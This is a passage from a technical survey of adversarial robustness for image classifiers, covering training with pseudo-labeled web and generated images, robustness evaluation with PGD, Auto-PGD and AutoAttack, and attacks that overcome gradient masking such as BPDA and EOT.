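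SVHN allows a direct test of how much the labels matter, because its extra digits have true labels that researchers can hide. Carmon and colleagues trained three networks at 4/255:

| Training images | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 73,000 labeled | 94.7 | 75.3 |
| The same plus 531,000 with pseudo-labels | 97.1 | 86.0 |
| The same plus 531,000 with true labels | 97.5 | 86.4 |

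The extra images added 10.7 points of accuracy under attack, and replacing the pseudo-labels with true labels added only 0.4 more. SVHN is a favorable case, though, because the extra digits are easier than the rest and only 1.6% of their pseudo-labels were wrong.

Uesato and colleagues ran a similar test with far fewer labels. They hid most of the labels in each training set and compared UAT++ with a network that saw the true labels, using a 20-step attack:

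| Dataset and budget | Labels | Extra images | Labels only (%) | With UAT++ (%) | With true labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 4,000 | 32,000 | 32.5 | 54.1 | 55.5 |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 1,000 | 60,000 | 66.0 | 84.4 | 86.2 |

According to the abstract of the UAT++ paper, the method captures over 95% of the improvement from labeled data. The true shares, calculated from the accuracies in the table, are lower but still high, at about 94% for CIFAR-10 and 91% for SVHN. The body of the paper gives 97.6% and 97.9%, which match the ratio of the two final accuracies (54.1 to 55.5, for example) rather than the ratio of the gains.

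The gain looks smaller under a stronger attack. Uesato's group also trained on all of CIFAR-10 plus 200,000 web images, with a network as large as the one from TRADES. Accuracy under the 20-step attack was 62.2%, compared with 57.1% for TRADES, a gain of 5.1 points. Under MultiTargeted, which targets each wrong class in turn, accuracy was 53.4%, compared with 52.6% for TRADES, a gain of 0.8 points. A network about three times as deep reached 56.3% under the same attack. The smaller networks had low accuracy under attack even on their training images, so they were probably too small to benefit fully from the extra data.

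### Irrelevant images

Both groups took their web images from 80 Million Tiny Images, which MIT researchers had built by entering tens of thousands of words into image search engines. It held 79 million pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, including the ones that were hand-labeled to make CIFAR-10. Most of the others show none of CIFAR-10's ten classes, so both groups had to filter them.

Carmon and colleagues trained a classifier on the ten CIFAR-10 classes plus a "not CIFAR-10" class. For each of the ten, they kept the 50,000 pictures that the classifier assigned to it most confidently. They estimate that 90% to 95% of the selected pictures are relevant, though many of those labeled "frog" or "deer" show neither animal.

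Uesato's group kept images whose search words matched a CIFAR-10 class and ranked them by the confidence of an ordinary ten-class classifier. Increasing the set from 100,000 images to 200,000 improved their results. With 500,000, accuracy under the 20-step attack fell from 62.2% to 58.0% and clean accuracy from 85.9% to 78.3%. They attribute the drop to irrelevant images. A set of the same size worked well for Carmon's group, perhaps because its classifier had an eleventh class, but the two groups' training settings also differed.

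In the Gaussian problem, if only a fraction α of the unlabeled examples carry any signal, self-training needs 1/α² times as many in total as it would if all of them did. That is four times as many when half carry signal and 100 times as many when a tenth do.

Carmon and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by replacing some or all of their 500,000 selected images with random ones from the collection. With about 80% of the selected images left, accuracy was close to that of the full set, and keeping 50% still gave a clear gain. When all the images were random, the gain was negligible, but adversarial training did no worse than with labeled images alone.

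Each added image also helps less as the set grows. In the same group's experiments, 100,000 images gave about half the gain of 500,000. With only 40,000, the network did worse than the published TRADES model, probably because the group had not adjusted the training settings for so few images. The group warns against extrapolating from these results.

Experiments that only hide CIFAR-10's labels overstate how well the method works, because they avoid the problem of irrelevant images. Uesato's group added either 32,000 unlabeled CIFAR-10 images or 32,000 unlabeled web pictures to 4,000 labeled images. Accuracy under attack was 54.1% with the CIFAR-10 images and 48.6% with the web pictures. The 5.5-point difference came from the work people had already done to check that each CIFAR-10 image was a realistic picture of a single object from one of the ten classes.

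### Copies of test images and the end of the collection

CIFAR-10 was drawn from 80 Million Tiny Images, so the larger collection also contained CIFAR-10's test images and pictures very similar to them. A network trained on these would score better on the test than on new images. Carmon's group removed every picture with an l2 distance of less than 2000/255, or about 7.8, from any test image, which left 65.8 million candidates. The pictures they inspected beyond this distance were substantially different from the test images.

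A pixel distance can still miss some copies, because the rotated and shifted images that Sharif's group measured were at least twice this distance from their originals. Uesato's group instead compared GIST features, which summarize the layout of a scene and should be less sensitive to small shifts.

In 2020, the MIT researchers withdrew the collection after Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane found that it used slurs as category names and contained offensive pictures. The MIT researchers considered the pictures too small and too numerous to check by hand, and asked others to stop using the collection and delete their copies. Results that depend on it remain in the literature, but no one can now get the full collection from its source to repeat the selection.

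### Generated images

Researchers can generate extra images instead of collecting them from the web. They train a generative model on the labeled training images, generate as many new images as they have the compute to train on, and add them to the adversarial training set. They label each generated image with either a classifier's prediction or the class they conditioned the generative model on.

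In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues reached 66.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 by adding generated images to the training. The images came from generative models trained only on the original training set. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), Wang, Pang and colleagues raised this to 70.7% with a newer diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image over many small steps.

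Generated images can help even though the generator is trained on no data that the classifier could not have used. One explanation follows from the argument for unlabeled data: the generator can supply new images on which to train for stable predictions, even if it adds no new knowledge about the classes. Gowal's group found that even unrealistic images drawn from a simple Gaussian distribution improved robustness somewhat.

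Bartoldson's group then studied how robust accuracy depends on the size of the network, the number of training images and the quality of the generated ones. Their scaling laws (2024) indicated that earlier record-setting models had used more computation than their accuracy required. One of the group's networks beat the previous record with 20% less computation for training and 70% less for classifying images. The same laws predict only slow further gains, so improving on the group's best robust accuracy, 73.7%, just by adding images and computation would take a lot of both. The most robust model in Bunzel's 2026 sample was only about 1.6 points better.

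According to *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025), all the top models on the public leaderboard RobustBench train on generated images. The paper also cites evidence that generated images still differ from real ones in quality and appearance, which limits how much a classifier can learn from them.

More images also mean more computation, because adversarial training has to attack each one. Ghosh and colleagues therefore select a smaller subset of the extra data. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) instead makes more use of the generator, by training on the diffusion model's internal representations as well as its generated images. The paper reports that these representations are themselves partly robust, and that they and the generated images improve the classifier's features in complementary ways.

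Near-copies of test images are less of a worry with generated images than with web collections if the generator was trained only on the training set. Such a generator can closely reproduce a test image only by chance or because the training set contains something similar. A generator trained on a larger web collection would need the same checks for near-copies as the collection itself.

### Wrong pseudo-labels

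Researchers disagree about how much wrong pseudo-labels matter. Uesato and colleagues tested this on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images, keeping the true labels of 4,000 and giving some of the others a random wrong class. Robust accuracy hardly changed when between 1% and 20% of the labels were wrong, and fell by less than 10 points when 50% were wrong.

Random label errors do less harm than a classifier's systematic ones, so the group also tested pseudo-labels from classifiers with error rates from 7% to 48%. Robust accuracy barely changed up to an error rate of 23%. At 48%, it was still 6.3 points higher than with the best method that used only the labeled images. In ordinary training, however, each point of systematic label error lowered clean accuracy by about 0.8 points. The group's explanation is that the unlabeled images mainly teach the network to keep its predictions stable, and a wrongly labeled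 image can still do that.

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2019) emphasize the opposite in *Where is the Bottleneck of Adversarial Learning with Unlabeled Data?* They trained a small network with 4,000 labeled CIFAR-10 images and varied the number of unlabeled images and the accuracy of their pseudo-labels. More accurate pseudo-labels clearly improved clean and robust accuracy, and pseudo-label quality mattered more as the number of unlabeled images grew.

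The two results are compatible. Uesato's group showed that adding images helps even when many of their labels are wrong, and Zhang, Han and colleagues showed that the same images help more when their labels are more accurate.

In robust self-training, a first classifier, trained only on the labeled images, labels all the unlabeled ones once. If there are few labeled images, its decision boundary may cut through a cluster that the unlabeled images would have revealed. To address this, Zhang, Han and colleagues propose robust co-training, in which two networks are trained to agree on the unlabeled images. Each network also trains on adversarial examples made against the other, which keeps the two different enough to correct each other's mistakes.

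### Training with very few labels

The quality of pseudo-labels matters most when labels are scarce. When Carmon et al. kept only 8,000 CIFAR-10 labels and treated all other images as unlabeled, robust self-training matched fully supervised training with all 50,000 labels. With 2,000 labels, it was only about 2 points behind. But the classifier used to select the web images was trained on all 50,000 labels, so these experiments depended on more human labels than the 8,000 or 2,000 kept.

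*Weakly Supervised Contrastive Adversarial Training for Learning Robust Features from Semi-supervised Data* (Zhang, Wu and Yang, 2025) took its unlabeled images from CIFAR-10 rather than the web. It kept the labels of 4,000 training images and treated the other 46,000 as unlabeled. Its method, WSCAT, takes pseudo-labels from Mean Teacher, a semi-supervised method in which a network learns from a running average of its own earlier versions.

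WSCAT also changes the inner maximization. To the search that TRADES uses, it adds a second goal: moving the network's internal representation of the image away from those of other images that the network assigns to the same class. The reasoning is that an ordinary attack may disturb only some of the fragile cues that the network relies on, which leaves it free to go on using the others. The results at 8/255 were:

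| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | 20-step PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, 4,000 labeled images only | 59.0 | 28.1 | 25.4 |
| Mean Teacher, no adversarial training | 88.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Robust self-training | 73.2 | 46.1 | 42.9 |
| WSCAT | 80.9 | 58.5 | 52.2 |

With 4,000 labels, WSCAT's accuracy under AutoAttack comes close to that of networks trained on all 50,000 labels, for which AdaGAT reports 51.7% with PGD training and 53.4% with TRADES. This comparison is rough because the networks and settings differ. WSCAT's accuracy is also more than 6 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. That drop is about twice as large as robust self-training's, so testing with PGD alone exaggerates WSCAT's advantage.

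Better pseudo-labels, rather than the new attack, account for a little under half of WSCAT's improvement over robust self-training. Zhang, Wu and Yang summarize each method by the harmonic mean of its clean accuracy and four accuracies under attack. This mean was 49.2 for robust self-training and 59.4 for WSCAT. It was 54.9 when WSCAT used pseudo-labels from ordinary training, as robust self-training does.

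Methods that use few labels still have little robustness on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100 with 10,000 labels, accuracy under AutoAttack was 16.6% for robust self-training and 21.9% for WSCAT. On images from 100 ImageNet classes, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels and also with 10,000 labels, it was 3.7% for robust self-training and 7.3% for WSCAT.

Another approach is to attack some training images with less than the full budget. In *Adversarial Training in Low-Label Regimes with Margin-Based Interpolation*, Ye, Kannan and Prasanna (2024) run PGD as usual and then search along the straight line between the original image and the attacked one for the point where the network's highest-scoring class leads the labeled class by a set margin. Images closer to the decision boundary therefore get smaller changes, and the maximum change allowed rises during training.

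For an unlabeled image, the method replaces the score of the labeled class with an average of all the class scores, weighted by the first classifier's probabilities. If that classifier is unsure, the margin is already large near the original image, so the search stops after a smaller change. The network then has to match an uncertain pseudo-label over only part of S(x̃), although the final test still allows the attacker the full perturbation budget.

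## Measuring robust accuracy with attacks of increasing strength

The CIFAR-10 network that Carmon and colleagues trained with 500,000 pseudo-labeled images shows how much measured robust accuracy at 8/255 depends on the attack. Carmon and colleagues tuned a PGD attack against it themselves, and Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack's four component attacks on it:

| Attack at 8/255 | How it searches | Accuracy left (%) |
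|---|---|---|
| None | | 89.69 |
| Square | Random changes, no gradients | 66.63 |
| Tuned PGD | Gradient steps of a fixed size | 62.5 |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy loss | Gradient steps that shrink when progress slows | 61.74 |
| FAB, targeted | Looks for the smallest change that reaches each wrong class | 60.12 |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR loss | Shrinking steps toward each wrong class | 59.54 |
| All four AutoAttack components | Keeps the worst result for each image | 59.53 |

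Square uses no gradients, yet it fools the network on 2,306 images that the network classifies correctly without an attack. That is about three quarters of the 3,016 images on which the four components together fool the network. The tuned PGD attack misses about 300 of those images.

### Steps, step size and restarts

The main settings of a PGD attack are the number of steps, the step size and the number of restarts. Each restart repeats the search from a new random point in S(x), and an image counts as robust only if every run fails. Carmon and colleagues also checked for a wrong answer after every step rather than only at the end of a run, because a search can reach an adversarial example and then move away from it.

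With five restarts, their network kept these accuracies:

| Steps | Step size 0.005 (%) | Step size 0.01 (%) | Step size 0.02 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 63.4 | 62.9 | 62.9 |
| 40 | 62.8 | 62.5 | 63.0 |
| 60 | 62.6 | 62.5 | 62.8 |

The smallest step size benefits most from extra steps. The largest step size covers almost a third of the range allowed for a pixel value, so it probably keeps overshooting the best points. Repeated runs of the same attack differed by about 0.05 points, so the smallest differences in the table are hard to interpret.

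The group settled on 40 steps of size 0.01. More restarts then lowered accuracy only slowly, from 62.7% with two to 62.4% with ten and 62.3% with twenty. The other attacks show that the true robust accuracy is almost 3 points lower, so when accuracy levels off under one attack, the cause may be the limits of that attack rather than the model's robustness.

Using a very large number of restarts can still lower measured robust accuracy. Carmon and colleagues cite a test of another network, pretrained adversarially on ImageNet, in which 1,000 restarts cut accuracy from 57.4% to 52.9%. That test used only a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test images, giving a standard error of about 1.6 points. Some of the drop may therefore come from the choice of images. The same network later had 54.92% accuracy under AutoAttack on the full test set.

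### Auto-PGD

The best fixed step size varies from one model to the next. Croce and Hein also found that with a fixed step size the loss usually levels off after a few steps, so running the attack for longer achieves little. Their Auto-PGD starts with a very large step and halves it when the search stops making progress:

```
input: image x, label y, budget ε, number of steps N

η ← 2ε                                   # step size
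at every step:
    z ← current image + η · sign(gradient), clipped to the allowed set
    next image ← current image
                 + 0.75 · (z − current image)
                 + 0.25 · (current image − previous image)
    clip the next image to the allowed set
    keep a copy of the image with the highest loss so far

at every checkpoint, halve η if
    fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or
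    η stayed the same at the last checkpoint and the highest loss
    has not improved since then
after halving η, continue from the image with the highest loss so far
```

The term with the factor 0.25 is momentum, which carries over part of the previous move. With ε = 8/255, the first step size is 16/255, the full width of each pixel's allowed range, so the early steps can cross that range. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If 16 or fewer of the first 22 steps raised the loss, the attack halves the step size to 8/255.

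The checkpoints fall at fixed fractions of the run, so a longer run spends more steps exploring before it narrows the search. In the experiments, the loss rose more slowly in longer runs but ended higher. The user has to choose only the number of steps.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 models trained for l-infinity robustness. The six versions used three step sizes, each with and without momentum, and every attack had 100 steps and five restarts. With cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD reduced accuracy further than the best of the six on 32 models. Average accuracy was 54.0% under Auto-PGD and 54.8% under the version of PGD that most often did best. The average gain is modest, but the best fixed step size differed between models, and testers using Auto-PGD don't have to find it.

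On most of the models where Auto-PGD did worse than constant-step PGD, a step of 2ε worked best. Steps that large make PGD behave more like a random search, which helps when a defense makes gradients misleading.

### Why cross-entropy can fail

An attack also needs a loss to maximize. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the log-probability loss that also serves in training. In terms of the class scores z (the logits), it is

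CE = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

and its gradient with respect to the image is

∇CE = (p_y − 1) ∇z_y + Σ_{i≠y} pᵢ ∇zᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of class i. If the network is almost certain of the correct class, p_y is close to 1 and all the other probabilities are close to 0, so every term nearly vanishes.

PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, so a tiny gradient is a problem only if rounding turns it into zero. Suppose the correct class's logit exceeds every other logit by 150. The other classes' probabilities are then about 10⁻⁶⁵, but single-precision numbers cannot represent positive values below about 10⁻⁴⁵. The computer rounds these probabilities to zero, so the gradient and its sign are also zero, and PGD leaves the image unchanged.

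Dividing every logit by the same positive number leaves the highest-scoring class unchanged, so it doesn't affect the classifier's answers or robustness, but it can greatly affect the attack. If the division reduces the top logit's lead from 150 to 15, the other probabilities are about 3 in 10 million, which a computer can represent easily.

Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a CIFAR-10 network from Atzmon and colleagues, using 1,000 test images and a budget of 0.031. They ran 100 steps of PGD on the original network and on copies with the logits divided by 10, 100 and 1,000. On the original, almost every entry of the gradient was exactly zero and the attack had little effect. Rescaling the logits alone gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness.

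Auto-PGD doesn't solve this problem, because no step size helps when the gradient is zero. With cross-entropy loss, it reduced this network's accuracy only from 81.30% (clean accuracy) to 79.67%, while the full AutoAttack reduced it to 40.22%.

### The CW and DLR losses

Carlini and Wagner introduced a loss that compares logits directly:

CW = −z_y + max_{i≠y} zᵢ

The CW loss is negative when the classifier is right and positive when it is wrong, and it does not flatten out when the network is confident. On the Atzmon network, Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to about 40% with the CW loss and to 79% with cross-entropy, using the same number of steps and restarts.

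The size of the CW loss still depends on the scale of the logits, so an extreme rescaling could in principle cause trouble again. Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

where z_(1) is the highest logit and z_(3) the third highest. Adding a constant to all the logits or multiplying them by a positive number leaves the DLR loss unchanged. Here are the three losses for a three-class network whose first class is correct:

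| Loss | Logits 10, 8, 4 | Logits 1,000, 800, 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.13 | 0 after rounding |
| CW | −2 | −200 |
| DLR | −0.33 | −0.33 |

The DLR loss is a safer default than the CW loss. Across all the models and versions of PGD, CW was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. One model where CW did better was the Atzmon network, which kept about 44.5% robust accuracy under Auto-PGD with DLR and less with CW.

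The network from Carmon and colleagues has no such problem with vanishing gradients, but the loss matters there too. These are its accuracies under attacks with 100 steps and five restarts:

| Loss | PGD, step ε/10 (%) | PGD, step ε/4 (%) | PGD, step 2ε (%) | Auto-PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 62.01 | 61.86 | 63.15 | 61.47 |
| CW | 60.73 | 60.72 | 62.20 | 60.48 |
| DLR | 60.98 | 60.88 | 62.41 | 60.64 |

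Switching from cross-entropy to either of the other losses gains about a point, while switching from the best fixed step size to Auto-PGD gains less than half a point. One likely reason is that cross-entropy can be higher for a correctly classified image than for a misclassified one. If an attack lowers the correct class's probability to 40% and raises three others to 20% each, the loss is 0.92, even though the classification is still correct. Lowering the correct class to 45% and raising one other class to 55% causes a misclassification with a loss of only 0.80.

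An attack's strength depends as much on its search procedure and settings as on its loss. Carmon and colleagues also ran the original Carlini–Wagner attack on 1,000 test images, and their network kept 64.9% accuracy, more than it did under their tuned PGD. The published TRADES network kept 65.0% under Carlini–Wagner and 55.4% under PGD.

### Targeting each wrong class

An untargeted attack with the CW or DLR loss pushes the image toward whichever wrong class currently has the highest score. That class may be unreachable within the budget even when another is reachable. A targeted attack picks a wrong class t and searches for a perturbation that raises its score above that of the correct class. Repeating this for each wrong class covers directions that the untargeted attack might miss.

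The targeted form of the DLR loss is

DLR_t = −(z_y − z_t) / (z_(1) − (z_(3) + z_(4))/2)

With the old denominator, the loss would be exactly −1 whenever the correct class had the highest logit and the target class had the third-highest, so its gradient would be zero. Using the average of the third- and fourth-highest logits in the denominator avoids this.

Croce and Hein compared five untargeted runs of Auto-PGD with nine targeted ones, all using the DLR loss. The targeted runs gave lower accuracy for 35 of the 36 models trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. Switching from untargeted to targeted runs lowered accuracy from 60.64% to 59.54% on the network from Carmon and colleagues, from 62.03% to 56.27% on the deep network that Uesato's group trained with unlabeled images, and from 48.41% to 35.93% on a network trained with sensible adversarial learning.

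The comparison is slightly uneven, because nine runs use 900 steps in total and five use 500. But when Carmon and colleagues raised the number of restarts from five to twenty with ordinary PGD, they gained only 0.2 points, so extra steps are unlikely to explain most of these gains.

Nine targets cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, which has 999 wrong classes for each image, the attack targets only the nine with the highest scores on the original image. Untargeted attacks did better on six of the nine MNIST models, an exception to the general pattern.

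### FAB and Square

The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) looks for the smallest change to an image that causes an error, whereas PGD looks for the highest loss within a fixed budget. At each step, FAB approximates the boundary between two classes as flat and uses this approximation to look for a nearby point on the other side. The attack succeeds if the smallest change it finds is within ε.

The untargeted version needs gradients for every class at each step, which takes too much time and memory when there are hundreds of classes. The targeted version considers only the correct class and one target at a time. On the network from Carmon and colleagues, robust accuracy under the targeted version was 60.12%, 0.6 points higher than under targeted Auto-PGD.

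Square is a black-box attack that uses only the scores the network returns. It changes randomly chosen squares of pixels and keeps each change that moves the scores closer to a misclassification. It needs many more tries because it doesn't use gradients. On CIFAR-10 it is usually the weakest of the four components, but on MNIST it was the strongest single attack, or tied for strongest, on all nine models.

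Mądry's MNIST network kept 90.57% accuracy under both versions of Auto-PGD and 88.56% under Square. Tramèr and Boneh found brightness thresholds in a network of the same design. These thresholds block gradient-based attacks, which may explain the gap.

### Combining them in AutoAttack

AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, untargeted, for one run of 100 steps.
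- Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, for 100 steps toward each of nine classes.
- Targeted FAB, also for 100 steps toward each of nine classes.
- Square, for one run of 5,000 queries.

If all four attacks fail on an image, AutoAttack has used 1,900 gradient steps and Square's 5,000 queries on it, compared with 200 gradient steps for the PGD attack that Carmon and colleagues tuned. Croce and Hein say AutoAttack takes about as much computation in total as the tested papers' own evaluations did on average.

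Taking the worst result for each image across the four attacks barely lowers robust accuracy on the network from Carmon and colleagues. Targeted Auto-PGD alone leaves it at 59.54% and all four attacks together leave it at 59.53%, a difference of one image. The drop is larger on a network trained with bilateral adversarial training. Targeted FAB alone leaves 29.10% and targeted Auto-PGD alone leaves 29.73%, but all four together leave 26.93% because they succeed on different images.

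Using varied attacks also protects against the failure of any one of them. On its worst model, cross-entropy Auto-PGD left accuracy 89 points higher than the best single attack did, and FAB's worst gap was 59 points. Targeted Auto-PGD was the most reliable, with a gap of less than 12 points on every model. Cross-entropy Auto-PGD stays in the set partly because it works best against randomized defenses, where an attack has to lower the network's confidence enough to succeed despite the noise.

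AutoAttack uses the same settings for every model, dataset and norm, so a defense's developers can't weaken the test by tuning it badly. Croce and Hein present it as a minimum test for new defenses and don't claim that it finds every adversarial example.

### The 2020 re-test

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models, 43 trained for l-infinity robustness and 6 for l2. For all but one, the robust accuracy they measured was lower than the published figure. It was more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 models and more than 30 points lower for 8 of those. Some of the published figures came from only part of the test set, which could explain small differences but not gaps this large.

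The ranking changed as well. The following table shows eight of the 25 CIFAR-10 networks tested at 8/255, with their ranks among the 25:

| Training method | Published (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Published rank | AutoAttack rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7 | 36.45 | 1 | 17 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 66.9 | 26.93 | 2 | 22 |
| Robust self-training | 62.5 | 59.53 | 3 | 1 |
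| Feature scattering | 60.6 | 36.64 | 4 | 16 |
| PGD training with early stopping | 58 | 53.42 | 6 | 4 |
| Uesato's method with unlabeled images | 56.30 | 56.03 | 9 | 2 |
| Local linearization | 52.81 | 52.84 | 13 | 5 |
| PGD training, Mądry's group | 47.04 | 44.04 | 17 | 10 |

The published robust accuracy of adversarial interpolation is 6 points higher than that of robust self-training. Under AutoAttack, it is 23 points lower than that of robust self-training and also lower than that of Mądry's network.

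The adversarial interpolation network shows how such an error can go undetected under both a gradient attack and a black-box attack. Its robust accuracy is 71.40% under cross-entropy Auto-PGD and 66.88% under Square, so both results seem to support the published 68.7%. Untargeted Auto-PGD with the DLR loss reduces it to 49.40%, and the targeted version reduces it to 37.54%. For this network, changing the loss and targeting each class lowered the measured accuracy far more than adding steps would have.

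AutoAttack lowered the published robust accuracy of the network from Uesato's group by only 0.27 points, because the group had already tested it with the MultiTargeted attack. The local linearization network was the only model whose published accuracy AutoAttack did not lower. Its developers had tested it using a version of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps, or 36,000 steps per image. AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of their result with about a nineteenth as many gradient steps, plus the queries for the Square attack.

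Targeted Auto-PGD alone gave lower accuracy than published for 45 of the 49 models. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy gave lower accuracy for only 21, although its automatic step size already made it stronger than most earlier versions of PGD. Many of the original evaluations had therefore used an unsuitable loss or too little variety in their attacks, and running the same attack for longer would not have fixed them.

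### What has improved since

Later work has mostly tried to choose the attacks automatically. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, introduced AutoAE, which builds a set of attacks from a pool of candidates. It starts with an empty set A and repeatedly adds the attack a and number of steps t with the highest value of

( Q(A with a run for t steps) − Q(A) ) / t

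where Q is the share of images that at least one attack in the set fools. An attack that fools the same images as those already chosen adds nothing, so the rule favors attacks that complement each other.

Liu and colleagues prove that this greedy method reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest success rate possible with the same total number of steps. This guarantee is loose, since AutoAE would only have to fool 32% of the images if the best possible set fooled half of them. It also applies only to the model and images used to build the set, so performance on other models has to be tested experimentally.

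AutoAE built its set of l-infinity attacks using 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images and a network that ranked only 49th on the RobustBench leaderboard. The set has four attacks and uses at most 1,000 steps in total, about half as many gradient steps as AutoAttack. In tests on 45 of the leaderboard's top models, this set and a similar one for l2 lowered the best known estimate of robust accuracy for 29 of them.

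AutoAE measured robust accuracy less than 0.1 percentage points below AutoAttack's figure for 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models tested under l-infinity, and at most 0.46 points below it for the other three. For the network from Carmon and colleagues, robust accuracy fell from 59.53% to 59.38%, which means 15 more images were misclassified. On five ImageNet models at 4/255, the reductions ranged from 0.18 to 1.44 points. AutoAttack tries only nine of the 999 wrong classes on ImageNet, which may leave more room for a stronger attack to lower accuracy.

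An earlier method, Composite Adversarial Attack, also reached 59.38% on that network. It runs its attacks in sequence, each starting from the previous one's result, and must search again for the best sequence for each defense. AutoAE took about half as much computation to build and used the same set of attacks on every model under a given norm. But AutoAE's pool contains only gradient-based attacks, with no counterpart to Square, so it is less suited than AutoAttack to models on which gradient-based attacks fail.

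*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) combines minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. It compares sets of these attacks, limited to 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries, with AutoAttack, whose number of queries varies by model. A single run of a minimum-norm attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy at every ε, because testers only have to count how many of the changes it found are smaller than each ε. FAB, one of AutoAttack's four components, is a minimum-norm attack, but the other three have to run again for each new ε.

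AutoAttack is still the usual test in 2026. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench. Researchers also use it in work on other subjects. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, use it to study how defenses against the reconstruction of training images affect robustness. They run it on 1,024 validation images, which is enough to detect large differences. But if accuracy is near 50%, the standard error is about 1.6 points, which is too large to establish a difference of a point or less between two models.

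Some papers shorten AutoAttack to save computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and cuts the number of steps from 100 to 40, on the grounds that vulnerable images usually fail early. Its accuracies are about 0.5 points higher than the leaderboard's for the same models. Comparisons within the paper are still fair because it tests every model the same way. Comparisons with figures from the full AutoAttack can mislead, however, because half a point is as large as AdaGAT's whole advantage over TRADES.

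## Checking whether a defense only hides its weaknesses

Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient of a loss with respect to the pixel values. If a defense makes that gradient zero, random or misleading, these attacks fail even when S(x) contains many adversarial examples. This effect, called gradient masking, raises measured robust accuracy without raising true robust accuracy, and running the same attack for longer may not reveal it.

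Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three causes of obfuscated gradients: steps with no useful derivative, randomness, and very long computations in which the gradient vanishes or explodes. Each needs a different remedy.

### Steps with no useful derivative

Suppose a defense rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. Raising a value from 0.42 to 0.43 has no effect because both round to 0.4, so the gradient is zero. But a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise 0.42 to 0.451, which rounds to 0.5, so the defense still has a weakness that the gradient doesn't show.

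Let g be the rounding step and f the classifier behind it. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is the derivative of g multiplied by the gradient for f, and the first factor is zero. Athalye and his co-authors replace that factor with the derivative of a smooth function that behaves much like g. If g(x) is close to x, the simplest stand-in is the identity, whose derivative is 1, so the attack uses

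∇ₓ L(f(g(x))) ≈ ∇ᵤ L(f(u)) at u = g(x)

This technique is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack still runs the real g to get the classifier's output, and uses the stand-in only to compute the gradient. Using the stand-in for both amounts to attacking a different classifier. When Athalye's team tried that, the attack failed completely on one defense and worked far less well on another. Each BPDA gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps.

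### Randomness

Some defenses randomly resize the image, drop pixels or switch off parts of the network each time they classify. A gradient computed for one random draw may be wrong for the next. The remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over n draws t₁, …, tₙ at every step:

∇ₓ E[L(f(t(x)))] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓ L(f(tᵢ(x)))

Restarting the attack many times can't replace averaging the gradient over a defense's randomness, because every step of every run still follows a noisy gradient. ME-Net, for example, is a defense that discards random pixels and reconstructs the image. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) first attacked it with BPDA alone in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, which reduced its accuracy to 35%. Averaging the gradient over 40 random masks at each step reduced it further to 15%.

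Testing a randomized classifier also requires defining when an attack succeeds, because the classifier may label the same image correctly one time and wrongly the next. Athalye's team sometimes counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

### Long computations and unsuitable losses

Defenses that "purify" an image often run a generative model many times before classifying. The repeated steps act like an extremely deep network, so gradients can vanish or explode during backpropagation. An attacker can avoid this with BPDA, which replaces the loop with a differentiable approximation on the backward pass. Another option is to search only among images that the purifier g leaves unchanged. The attacker writes x = h(z), where h is differentiable and g(h(z)) = h(z), and follows the gradient with respect to z.

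Gradients can also vanish because the class scores (logits) are badly scaled, as in the logit-rescaling experiment on the Atzmon network. The remedy is then a different loss. One defense that Tramèr's team studied gives the closest class a score near 0 and the others scores near −200. Dividing the scores by a constant helped the attack only a little. The network classifies an image by comparing its internal features with a fixed center for each class, so the team directly minimized the distance between those features and each wrong center. The defense then failed almost completely.

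These are results for five defenses at a budget of 0.031. The one with random resizing classifies ImageNet photographs and the others CIFAR-10 images.

| Defense | What spoils the gradient | Remedy | Accuracy under earlier attacks (%) | Accuracy under the new attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of 0s and 1s | Smooth stand-in | 50 | 0 |
| Random resizing and padding | Randomness | Averaging | 32.8 | 0 |
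| PixelDefend | Long purification loop | Identity as stand-in | 46 | 9 |
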